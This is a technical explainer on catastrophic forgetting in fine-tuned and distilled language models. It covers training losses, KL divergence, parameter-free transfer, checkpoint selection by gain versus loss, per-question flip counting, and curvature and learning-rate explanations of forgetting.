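# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned and distilled language models, and whether transfer without changing weights avoids it

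## Fine-tuning, distillation, forgetting and frozen weights

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something new destroys abilities it already had. It matters for large language models because few organisations use them without further training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical questions, or a small company might train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one, and the result is sometimes worse at arithmetic or reading comprehension than the model they started from. One proposed solution is to leave the model's weights unchanged and supply the new ability from outside while it runs. Whether that avoids the problem depends partly on what counts as forgetting.

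### What training changes

A language model is a function that takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. The model's weights, billions of numbers written together as $\theta$, determine the function, and they change during training but not during ordinary use. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, $\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$ is the probability of the answer's $n$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

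In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies prompts with example answers, and training adjusts the weights to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_n \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}).$$

The loss reaches zero only if the model gives probability 1 to every token of the example. The formula gives a comma the same weight as the digit that determines the answer, and it has no term for whether the example is correct.

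Reinforcement learning (RL) with a correctness reward trains a model on answers it has just written. A checker gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training raises the expected reward, written $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y)$ in *Distill Where You Fail* (2026). The update is much like SFT on the model's own text, except that it multiplies each token's term by an "advantage", a number that is positive for better answers and negative for worse ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Youtu-Agent Team, *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2025). When rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $q$ of the group is right, *Token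 Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the advantages as $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for right answers and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for wrong ones. With two right answers out of eight, these are $+1.73$ and $-0.58$, so a rare right answer has a large effect on the update. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the weights. Standard GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

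Distillation needs two models, a teacher and a student, and only the student's weights change. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y} \mathcal{D}\big(\pi_S^\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

For a text $y$ of length $L_y$ from a source $\rho$, the formula averages the difference $\mathcal{D}$ between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities over all positions. It does not specify which measure to use for $\mathcal{D}$ or which source to use for $\rho$.

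### KL divergence and the source of the text

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Both divergences are zero when student and teacher agree exactly. Otherwise, they can rank students differently. Suppose a teacher gives the three tokens in its vocabulary probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A "narrow" student gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while an "even" student gives each a third. Using natural logarithms, the forward KL for the narrow student is 0.49 log(0.49/0.96) + 0.49 log(0.49/0.02) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.02), or about 1.24. The other figures are calculated the same way.

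| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Even (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lower for the even student, and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the narrow student for giving the second token almost no probability. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalises the even student for putting a third of its probability on a token to which the teacher gives almost none. Forward KL is therefore often called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

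Training is on-policy when the text comes from the model in training, as it stands at that moment, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else. SFT on a fixed set of examples is off-policy. RL as described above is on-policy. Distillation can be either: with $\rho = \pi_T$ the student trains on the teacher's text, and with $\rho = \pi_S$ it writes the text itself and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. (Self-distillation fine-tuning even does without a separate teacher, since a copy of the model that has seen the answer takes the part.)

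Piskorz and colleagues insist that "on-policy" and "reverse KL" are two separate choices, though people often treat them as one. The source of the text determines which positions the student practises on, and the direction of the KL determines how to compare the two models at those positions. People often pair the choices because a token drawn from the teacher gives an unbiased one-sample estimate of forward KL, and a token drawn from the student does the same for reverse KL. Since the teacher's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, minimising the estimated forward KL on teacher-written text amounts to plain SFT on that text. When the full probabilities of both models are available, though, any combination of text source and KL direction is possible.

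### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting came from

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of training on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. Accuracy fell in the first rounds even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

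Researchers knew that new learning disturbs old learning in both networks and people, but they were surprised by how quickly networks forgot. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen tried to reproduce that experiment with a network, it quickly forgot the first list. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. As learning went on, these networks also often got worse at telling studied items from new ones.

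French attributes catastrophic forgetting to such networks' use of one set of weights for everything they know. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one case to the next, but it also means that adjusting them for one case disturbs the others. The wider problem was already known as the stability–plasticity dilemma, which Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, dates to his own work of 1980. A learning system needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep the old. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe a continuum with catastrophic forgetting at one end and "entrenchment" at the other, where early learning is so firmly fixed that the system hardly learns later material. A cure for forgetting can therefore fail by preventing learning, which is a risk for later remedies such as elastic weight consolidation, which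 penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

A 1993 result gave some reason to hope that language models would avoid catastrophic forgetting. According to French, McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared in highly regular domains when the network had first trained on a random sample of the domain. Language is regular, and a large language model has trained on an enormous sample of it.

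The hope did not survive testing, at least in that simple form. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of roughly 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying text, empathetic dialogue, asking questions, explaining, and writing headlines to order. The models improved on these tasks. BLOOMZ-7.1B, for instance, went from 51.5 to 68.7 on a similarity score for explanations. Before and after the sequence the researchers also tested abilities that none of the five tasks aimed at, with these average scores in per cent:

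| Model | Domain knowledge | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 29.4 → 24.8 | 52.8 → 47.8 | 38.3 → 31.6 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

The domain-knowledge test, MMLU, offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Three of the four models finished at about that level. The study also found that larger models forgot more, but BLOOMZ-1.1B began at 27.2% on MMLU, so its score could fall very little before reaching the level of guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' better starting scores may explain the pattern.

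They also conclude that broad instruction tuning beforehand protects a model from forgetting, but the evidence for that is mixed. Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, and it lost far less than LLaMA did. But BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM on all three tests, though it started higher and finished slightly higher. The study used a single order of tasks and models that are now small and old, so it is best read as an early demonstration that the problem exists. It also shows that "catastrophic" had come to include much milder forgetting. Alpaca's seven-point drop in reading comprehension is a real loss, but McCloskey and Cohen's network lost everything it had first learned.

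### Adding an ability without touching the weights

If shared weights cause forgetting, one response is to leave them unchanged. Parameter-free transfer does this by giving a model knowledge or a skill at the time of use. The new knowledge or skill can enter in three places other than the weights.

Knowledge can be added through the prompt, without changing the weights, as instructions, worked examples, retrieved documents or stored advice. *TED* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method closely modelled on distillation. The student attempts a question several times. A teacher model compares the attempts with its own solution and the correct answer, then adds, rewrites or deletes items in a list of general advice, $E$, which goes into the student's later prompts. Ordinary distillation would use the same comparison to update the weights, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$,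 where $\eta$ is the learning rate. TED updates the list instead, $E \leftarrow \text{Update}(E;\cdot)$.

A behaviour can also be added by steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes, while the model runs. In the simplest form, an activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with the wanted behaviour and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. One common way to compute $v$, described by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) in *From Weights to Activations*, is to subtract the average activations on texts without the behaviour from the average on texts with it. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead take the difference in activations between a model that has a skill and a related model that lacks it, then map the result into a third model of another size.

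The last place is the output. Just before a model produces probabilities it produces logits, raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small model in two versions, before and after fine-tuning, and add the difference in their logits to those of a large model $M$:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big[s_{M} + s_{M^+} - s_{M^-}\big]$$

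Here $s_{M^+}$ comes from the tuned small model and $s_{M^-}$ from the untuned one. The large model's weights stay fixed, and its output at every token is adjusted by the change that tuning produced in the small model's output. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning, using a model with 1.5 billion weights to guide one with 32 billion.

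"Parameter-free" and "training-free" are loose names, because each of these methods fits something to data and saves it outside the weights of the model that receives the ability. TED's advice is a stored text that grows and changes over a training set. Balasubramanian and colleagues choose the steering strength and three other settings by grid search on held-out data. Proxy-tuning needs a small model that has been trained by ordinary gradient descent. The distinction from fine-tuning is also unclear, since LoRA counts as fine-tuning but trains a small, removable addition to fixed weights.

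### Forgetting and side effects

The Youtu-Agent Team, whose method also keeps a stored library of advice in the prompt, write that freezing the weights "fully preserves the generalization power" of the model. The claim runs together two things that need separate names. Let $A(\theta, c)$ be a model's average accuracy on a set of older tasks, with weights $\theta$ and an intervention $c$ in place, where $c$ is a prompt, a steering vector or a logit correction. Then

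$$\text{forgetting} = A(\theta_{\text{old}}, \text{none}) - A(\theta_{\text{new}}, \text{none})$$

$$\text{side effect} = A(\theta_{\text{old}}, \text{none}) - A(\theta_{\text{old}}, c)$$

Freezing the weights makes the first quantity zero, because $\theta_{\text{new}}$ and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are identical. Without the prompt or the vector, the model gives the same probabilities as before for every input. No experiment is needed to show this. Ostermann and colleagues similarly note that researchers seldom measure what they call reversibility, because the answer is usually trivial.

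The second quantity is not small by definition. Ostermann and colleagues list it under a different criterion, specificity, and warn that steering one attribute may disturb others, because models often represent several concepts in overlapping directions. An intervention on frozen weights can also lower performance on the task it is meant to improve. When the Youtu-Agent Team gave QwQ-32B a library of advice for a web-search test, the model's accuracy on a single attempt fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, although the share of questions it solved at least once in three attempts rose by two percentage points. Deleting the library would reverse both changes.

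The value of the guarantee depends on how people use the model. If the advice or the vector is present only for requests that need the new skill, all other requests run on the original model and the older abilities are unaffected. If an operator leaves it on for every request, a side effect harms the user as much as forgetting would, even though the original weights are unchanged. The owner of a fine-tuned model can also switch back to the original by keeping a copy of the old weights, but this requires storing a second full model rather than a paragraph of text or a single vector.

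## Measuring what a model gained and lost, and selecting a checkpoint

Fine-tuning usually produces several checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, from different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update) and stopping points. Someone who wants a new ability without losing old ones has to choose one of these checkpoints or go back to the original model, so they need to know how much each checkpoint gained and lost.

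### Choosing the tests

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights, separately on three tasks: multiple-choice chemistry questions, calls to software tools, and US bar exam questions. Before training, the model scored 34%, 41% and 50% respectively. The researchers wanted low starting scores because a model already near the maximum has little left to learn, and it may seem to keep its old abilities only because training barely changed it.

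To measure the loss, they tested nine existing abilities before and after training: general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, avoiding popular misconceptions, following instructions, writing code, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The list should stay the same for every checkpoint, because otherwise it is easy to end up reporting only the abilities the model kept.

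They also split almost every test set in two, selecting checkpoints on the smaller part and reporting results on the rest. The best of many checkpoints usually leads partly by luck on the questions used to select it, and testing on new questions removes that advantage. The tool task had only 97 test questions, too few to split, so its reported gains may be slightly too high.

The score for the new task has to reflect whether answers are correct, because a model can learn to sound like its training text while getting worse at the subject. In *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026), repeated fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model on textbook prose raised the character overlap between its answers and reference answers from 0.292 to 0.506, and a language model judge preferred one tuned version in 69% of comparisons. But accuracy on objective questions from the same field fell from 70.9% to 67.1–68.4%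 in every run longer than one pass through the data. Even on machine learning, the largest subject in the training data, the version in production dropped from 71.3% to 67.2%.

### Gain, loss and rules for trading them

Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_\lambda$ the weights after training with settings $\lambda$. The new-task gain is

$$G(\lambda) = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta_\lambda) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\theta_0).$$

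The prior-capability loss, $L(\lambda)$, is forgetting as defined earlier, averaged over the older abilities. The gain, $G$, and the loss are both in percentage points. Joshi and colleagues use two rules to select a checkpoint. One maximises the joint utility, $U = G - L$. The other maximises $G$ among checkpoints with $L \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed limit of, say, two points.

Before choosing a selection rule, we can often discard checkpoints that gained less and lost more than another. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to classify the stance of Chinese texts. A learning rate of $10^{-7}$ gave a gain of 12.0 points and an average loss of 0.1 on four older tasks, while a rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ gave a gain of 9.7 and a loss of 3.0. The first model is better on both measures, so we can discard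 the second if only these measures matter. The checkpoints left after all such removals form the Pareto frontier, on which more gain always comes with more loss.

The frontier also gives a fair way to compare training methods. A method may forget little only because it learned little, so its loss should be judged alongside its gain. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, taught three models with about 3 to 4 billion weights new facts from engineering documents and, separately, from biomedical articles. With LoRA, the models lost an average of 13.7 points on older tests and gained 5.1 points on the new material. With ordinary SFT, they lost 28.1 and gained 15.2. LoRA lost about half as much and learned about a third as much, so these averages do not show which method would forget less for the same amount of learning. To make that comparison, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's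 Razor*, trained dozens of models per method with different settings and compared the methods' frontiers at the same level of new-task performance.

### Selecting a model for chemistry

For SFT, Joshi and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three batch sizes each, and trained every one of the 21 combinations three times. On the chemistry task, which they call Science, two selection rules led to these results:

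| Selection rule | Gain | Loss | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint utility | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Highest new-task score | 36.8 | 8.5 | 28.3 |

Choosing a checkpoint by the chemistry score alone adds 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of loss. The extra gain may be due to chance. With 407 test questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points from sampling the questions, although comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error in their difference. The extra loss is much better established because it was measured on more than 30,000 questions.

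This also happens outside chemistry. On the tool task, two SFT configurations differed by 1.03 points in accuracy (one question out of 97), but by 9.3 points on a set of six older abilities. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the damage to general abilities. Many published comparisons of SFT with on-policy training depend on such settings.

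The two rules can also lead to very different choices. On the law task, the SFT model with the highest joint utility gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. With a loss budget of two or three points, the largest gain was 7.3 points. A firm that uses the model only for legal questions might reasonably prefer the first model, but someone running a general assistant probably would not.

Joint utility gives gain and loss equal weight, but the loss is an average over nine abilities, so one extra point in law makes up for a nine-point fall in mathematics. A more flexible version is $U_\beta = G - \beta L$, where $\beta$ is the value of a point of older ability relative to a point on the new task. In the chemistry example, the model with the highest new-task score has the highest utility only if $\beta$ is below $2.2/7.1$, or about 0.31. Shi and colleagues use this kind of calculation to test their conclusions,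 and report the range of weights over which their preferred method outperforms the methods they compared it with. This range is more informative than a single score because readers can check whether it includes the weight they would choose.

### Losses within a small average

The chemistry model's average loss of 1.4 points consists of very different changes in the nine abilities:

| Older ability (test) | Form of answer | Before (%) | Change (points) |
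|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Written | 73.3 | −9.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Written | 21.5 | −3.6 |
| Avoiding misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Choice | 47.9 | −2.5 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | Written | 77.2 | −2.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Written | 72.3 | −2.1 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | Choice | 62.0 | −0.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Choice | 71.8 | −0.3 |
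| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | Choice | 71.0 | +1.7 |
| Writing code (MBPP and HumanEval) | Written | 60.1 | +5.8 |

An improvement in code offsets most of the fall in instruction following. Shi and colleagues avoid this by counting only declines:

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ \text{before}_k - \text{after}_k)$$

For the table, this gives 2.2 points instead of 1.4. They also report the largest single decline, which here is 9.0. That figure matters more than either average to a user who depends on one particular ability. In the stance experiment by Cho and colleagues, the model that lost 3.0 points on average lost 19.6 on its worst task.

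The amount of forgetting measured depends heavily on whether a test requires a written answer. At the highest learning rate in the study by Joshi and colleagues, scores for abilities that require a written answer fell by about 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method, while multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8. With ordinary SFT, Shi and colleagues found that scores on four tests with written answers fell by 35 points on average, while the MMLU score fell by 0.4. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, so the model didn't have to write anything.

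The models' median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The original model wrote a 155-word letter, while the tuned model wrote one eight-word sentence beginning with a capital. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning questions, the grading program could find no final answer in 45% of responses, up from 6%.

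Part of the measured loss is therefore a failure to present answers in the expected form. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models trained heavily on code, which sometimes put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number where the test required a letter. How much forgetting a researcher measures in such models depends on how the grading program extracts answers. These failures still matter to users, who need usable answers. It helps to include both kinds of test and to read some of the failed responses. Multiple-choice questions scored like MMLU would, on their own, have shown almost no damage in Shi and colleagues' models.

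### Counting questions that flip

Even the score on a single test is an average. Harmon and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to measure knowledge, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the model's answers to each question before and after training. Forgetting is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting.

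Gains and losses can almost cancel. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 0.05 points, so the usual measure would have shown no forgetting.

Studies count the questions that change from right to wrong, but divide that count by different totals. Harmon and colleagues divide by all questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such change a negative flip and divide by the questions that the old model answered correctly. If a model starts at 50% accuracy and 4% of all questions flip from right to wrong, the first method gives 4% and the second gives 8%. Cho and colleagues' "retention" is 100% minus the second rate, or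 92% in this example.

Guessing complicates the count for multiple-choice questions. Two models that guess independently on yes-or-no questions will show right-to-wrong flips on a quarter of them, though neither knows anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, its lucky guesses then make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions, and the expected share of right-to-wrong flips from luck alone is

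$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 12% of questions going from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Lucky guesses account for $(0.2/3)\times 0.3$, or 2%, of questions in each direction. Subtracting them leaves 10% forgetting and no backward transfer. The formula assumes that the model's guesses after training are independent of its earlier ones. A fine-tuned model probably repeats many of its old guesses, so the correction removes too much.

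With this method, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 trained models with the versions they came from. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while the tuned models correctly answered many mathematics questions that the earlier versions had got wrong. Larger models generally forgot less, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues reported in 2023.

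Randomness in the answers is another source of false flips. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers from the models' probabilities, so a few flips would appear even between two runs of the same model. To separate this noise from real change, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two successive versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. A statistical test borrowed from clinical psychology showed that 11.0% of questions had reliably improved and 10.3% had reliably worsened. Some of that movement is expected, since a question the old model almost always got right can hardly improve. The two versions also differ by a general update from the developer, so the comparison doesn't show how often fine-tuning on one task has this effect.

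Cacioli checked the usual method, which asks each question once and always takes the model's most probable next token. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged as changed had not reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three sampled answers per question are enough for a reliability of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Reducing the cost of selection

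All this testing takes a lot of computing. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their study used about 3,000 GPU hours. A warning sign during training would let someone stop a bad run without testing older abilities. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss on the new task and used several measures of distance to track how far the weights had moved. Neither the loss nor the distance differed noticeably between runs that caused catastrophic forgetting and runs that did not.

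Other studies also give little reason to rely on weight changes to judge forgetting. In a small image-classifying network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a model that matches images with text. Among runs within two points of the best accuracy on a new task, selecting by weight change picked one with 23.0% retention, although 86.2% was attainable.

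An alternative that takes less compute is to test an existing ability early in training. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a short trial run followed by a single test from outside the new domain, using the drop in score to estimate later forgetting. This is plausible, since Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in training. But its usefulness depends on the choice of test. MMLU, for example, would have given no useful warning about Shi and colleagues' models.

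Joshi and colleagues suggest reducing the work by testing only some of the older abilities. In their runs, most of the nine abilities rose and fell together, so a few might stand in for the rest. They tried all 84 groups of three on the chemistry task, and 23 led to the same SFT and self-distillation checkpoints as the full set. From these they picked MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which cover knowledge, mathematics and safety. These three tests also led to the same checkpoints as all nine on the tool and law tasks. This reduces the work only from the second task onward, because someone has to run the full set once to find a good group. The group is also better for ranking checkpoints than for describing them, because these three tests would not have revealed the nine-point fall in instruction following.

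Their other method tests fewer configurations. It starts with the smallest batch size and the middle one of the seven learning rates. The search moves to lower rates if the older abilities fall by more than two points and to higher rates otherwise, halving the remaining range each time. After three configurations, no rates are left. The search then takes the configuration with the highest joint utility and tries the next larger batch size at the same learning rate, continuing only if that helps. The larger batch size did not help on any of the three tasks, so the search ended after four configurations instead of 21.

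The search's result was as good as the full sweep's on the chemistry and tool tasks, but its joint utility was 2.72 points lower on the law task. The two-point threshold probably explains the difference, because it steers the search away from high learning rates, and the SFT model with the best joint utility on the law task lost 9.9 points. Anyone unwilling to accept that much forgetting would have rejected that model anyway. The researchers designed the search after seeing that low learning rates and small batches worked well, and they tested it on runs they had already completed, so it may perform less well on other models and tasks.

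## Why training on new material damages old abilities

French attributed catastrophic forgetting to shared weights, which explain why training on new material can damage old abilities, but not why two runs that learn the same material can forget very different amounts. That difference depends on how the loss on old material changes as the weights move.

### The curvature of the old loss

Suppose training on new material moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + d$. If the displacement $d$ is small, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss on old material:

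$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+d) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the old loss at $\theta_0$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. If earlier training brought the old loss close to a minimum, the slope is about zero and the damage is about $\frac{1}{2} d^\top H d$. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) derives this result for networks that learn one task after another. A language model is unlikely to be at an exact minimum for every old ability. Where the slope isn't zero, a small step can improve an old ability, which may be one reason Joshi and colleagues' chemistry model got better at writing code.

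In a model with two weights and $H = \text{diag}(100, 1)$, the old loss is 100 times as curved along the first weight as along the second. Moving the weights by $d_1$ and $d_2$ causes damage of $50d_1^2 + 0.5d_2^2$. Suppose any displacement with $d_1 + d_2 = 1$ solves the new task perfectly.

| Solution | $d$ | Distance moved | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the first weight | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 50 |
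| Plain gradient descent | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| Change only the second weight | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Least damage | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.495 |

If the new loss is $\frac{1}{2}(d_1+d_2-1)^2$, its slope is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The least damaging solution has $d_2 = 100d_1$, which puts nearly all of the change on the second weight. All four solutions perform equally well on the new task, but the worst does about 100 times as much damage as the best. The solution that gradient descent finds is the closest to the original weights, but it does 25 times as much damage as one further away. This helps explain why the distance that weights moved predicted forgetting so poorly in the studies by Joshi and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues.

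Mirzadeh and colleagues simplify the formula to an upper bound, $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert d\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. The bound is exact only if the weights move in that direction. The bound for the least damaging solution above is 49, about 100 times the true value. The researchers warn that the bound is likely to be loose in networks with many weights.

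They tested the idea on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, and then the same digits in a different shuffle. For each task they used either settings that favour flat minima, such as dropout and a decaying learning rate, or settings that do not. Their forgetting score for the first task was 1.6 with the flat settings for both tasks and 19.4 without them. Using the flat settings only for the first task gave 4.8, and using them only for the second gave 12.5. How the network learned the old task therefore mattered more than how it learned the new one.

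The approximation fails if the weights move far enough. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the bound is then uninformative, although in its experiments, networks of different sizes still forgot more where the curvature was higher. *PLATE* (2026) uses the same expansion to derive the design rule that training should change the weights only in directions where the old loss has little curvature.

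### What the learning rate changes

In the two-weight example, the learning rate $\eta$ has no effect on the damage. Each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-2\eta$, so gradient descent reaches (0.5, 0.5) at any rate between 0 and 1. The example therefore doesn't capture the large effect that the learning rate has on forgetting in real models.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, look at the damage from one training step. They prove that

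$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}} + C_2\,\eta^2 L_{\text{batch}},$$

where $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on the new examples used in that step, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants for the network. The proof starts from the fact that a step moves the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient of the new loss. If the network is smooth enough, this movement can change the log-probability of any old answer only by a limited amount. The size of the gradient in turn depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that gap to $\sqrt{2L}$ for a loss of $L$. The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, and inputs and weights that stay within a bounded range. It does not need the old loss to be at a minimum.

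This is a worst-case limit and gives no information about the direction of the step. It is also loose for very unlikely tokens. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the total gap is $2(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 2. At a probability of 5%, where the loss is about 3, the gap is already 1.9. At a loss of 8, the gap is still about 2, but the limit from Pinsker's inequality has risen to 4. The paper does not claim that its limit is tight.

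They use it to motivate a schedule called FINCH, which divides a base learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a maximum rate. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. They tested FINCH on two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, and three tasks: following instructions in Galician, answering chemistry questions, and learning facts about 200 fictional authors. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the fictional authors:

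| Training | New-task accuracy (%) | Average change on four older tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

Summed over all six combinations of model and task, the average changes were −61.9 points for SFT and −3.9 for FINCH. This gap probably overstates FINCH's benefit. Prashant and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint by its new-task score alone, which can add a lot of forgetting for very little gain. For the small learning rate, they used the largest rate that kept the average loss under two points on validation data. A rate between that and the one used for SFT might have kept most of the gain with less forgetting.

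The experiments also support the schedule better than they support the proof. They used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so a high-loss batch doesn't produce the proportionally larger step it would under plain gradient descent. This also weakens one of the controls, which capped the size of the gradient. A cap 100 times lower than usual still left 8.3 points of forgetting, but AdamW would cancel much of the effect of such a cap.

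Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer an explanation that does not depend on large gradients. They fine-tuned four models, each with about 1 billion weights, on assistant conversations at a range of constant learning rates. Among runs compared at the same training loss, those with higher learning rates scored lower on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. A simple limit on how much a model can store would not predict this, since all the runs had fitted the new material equally well.

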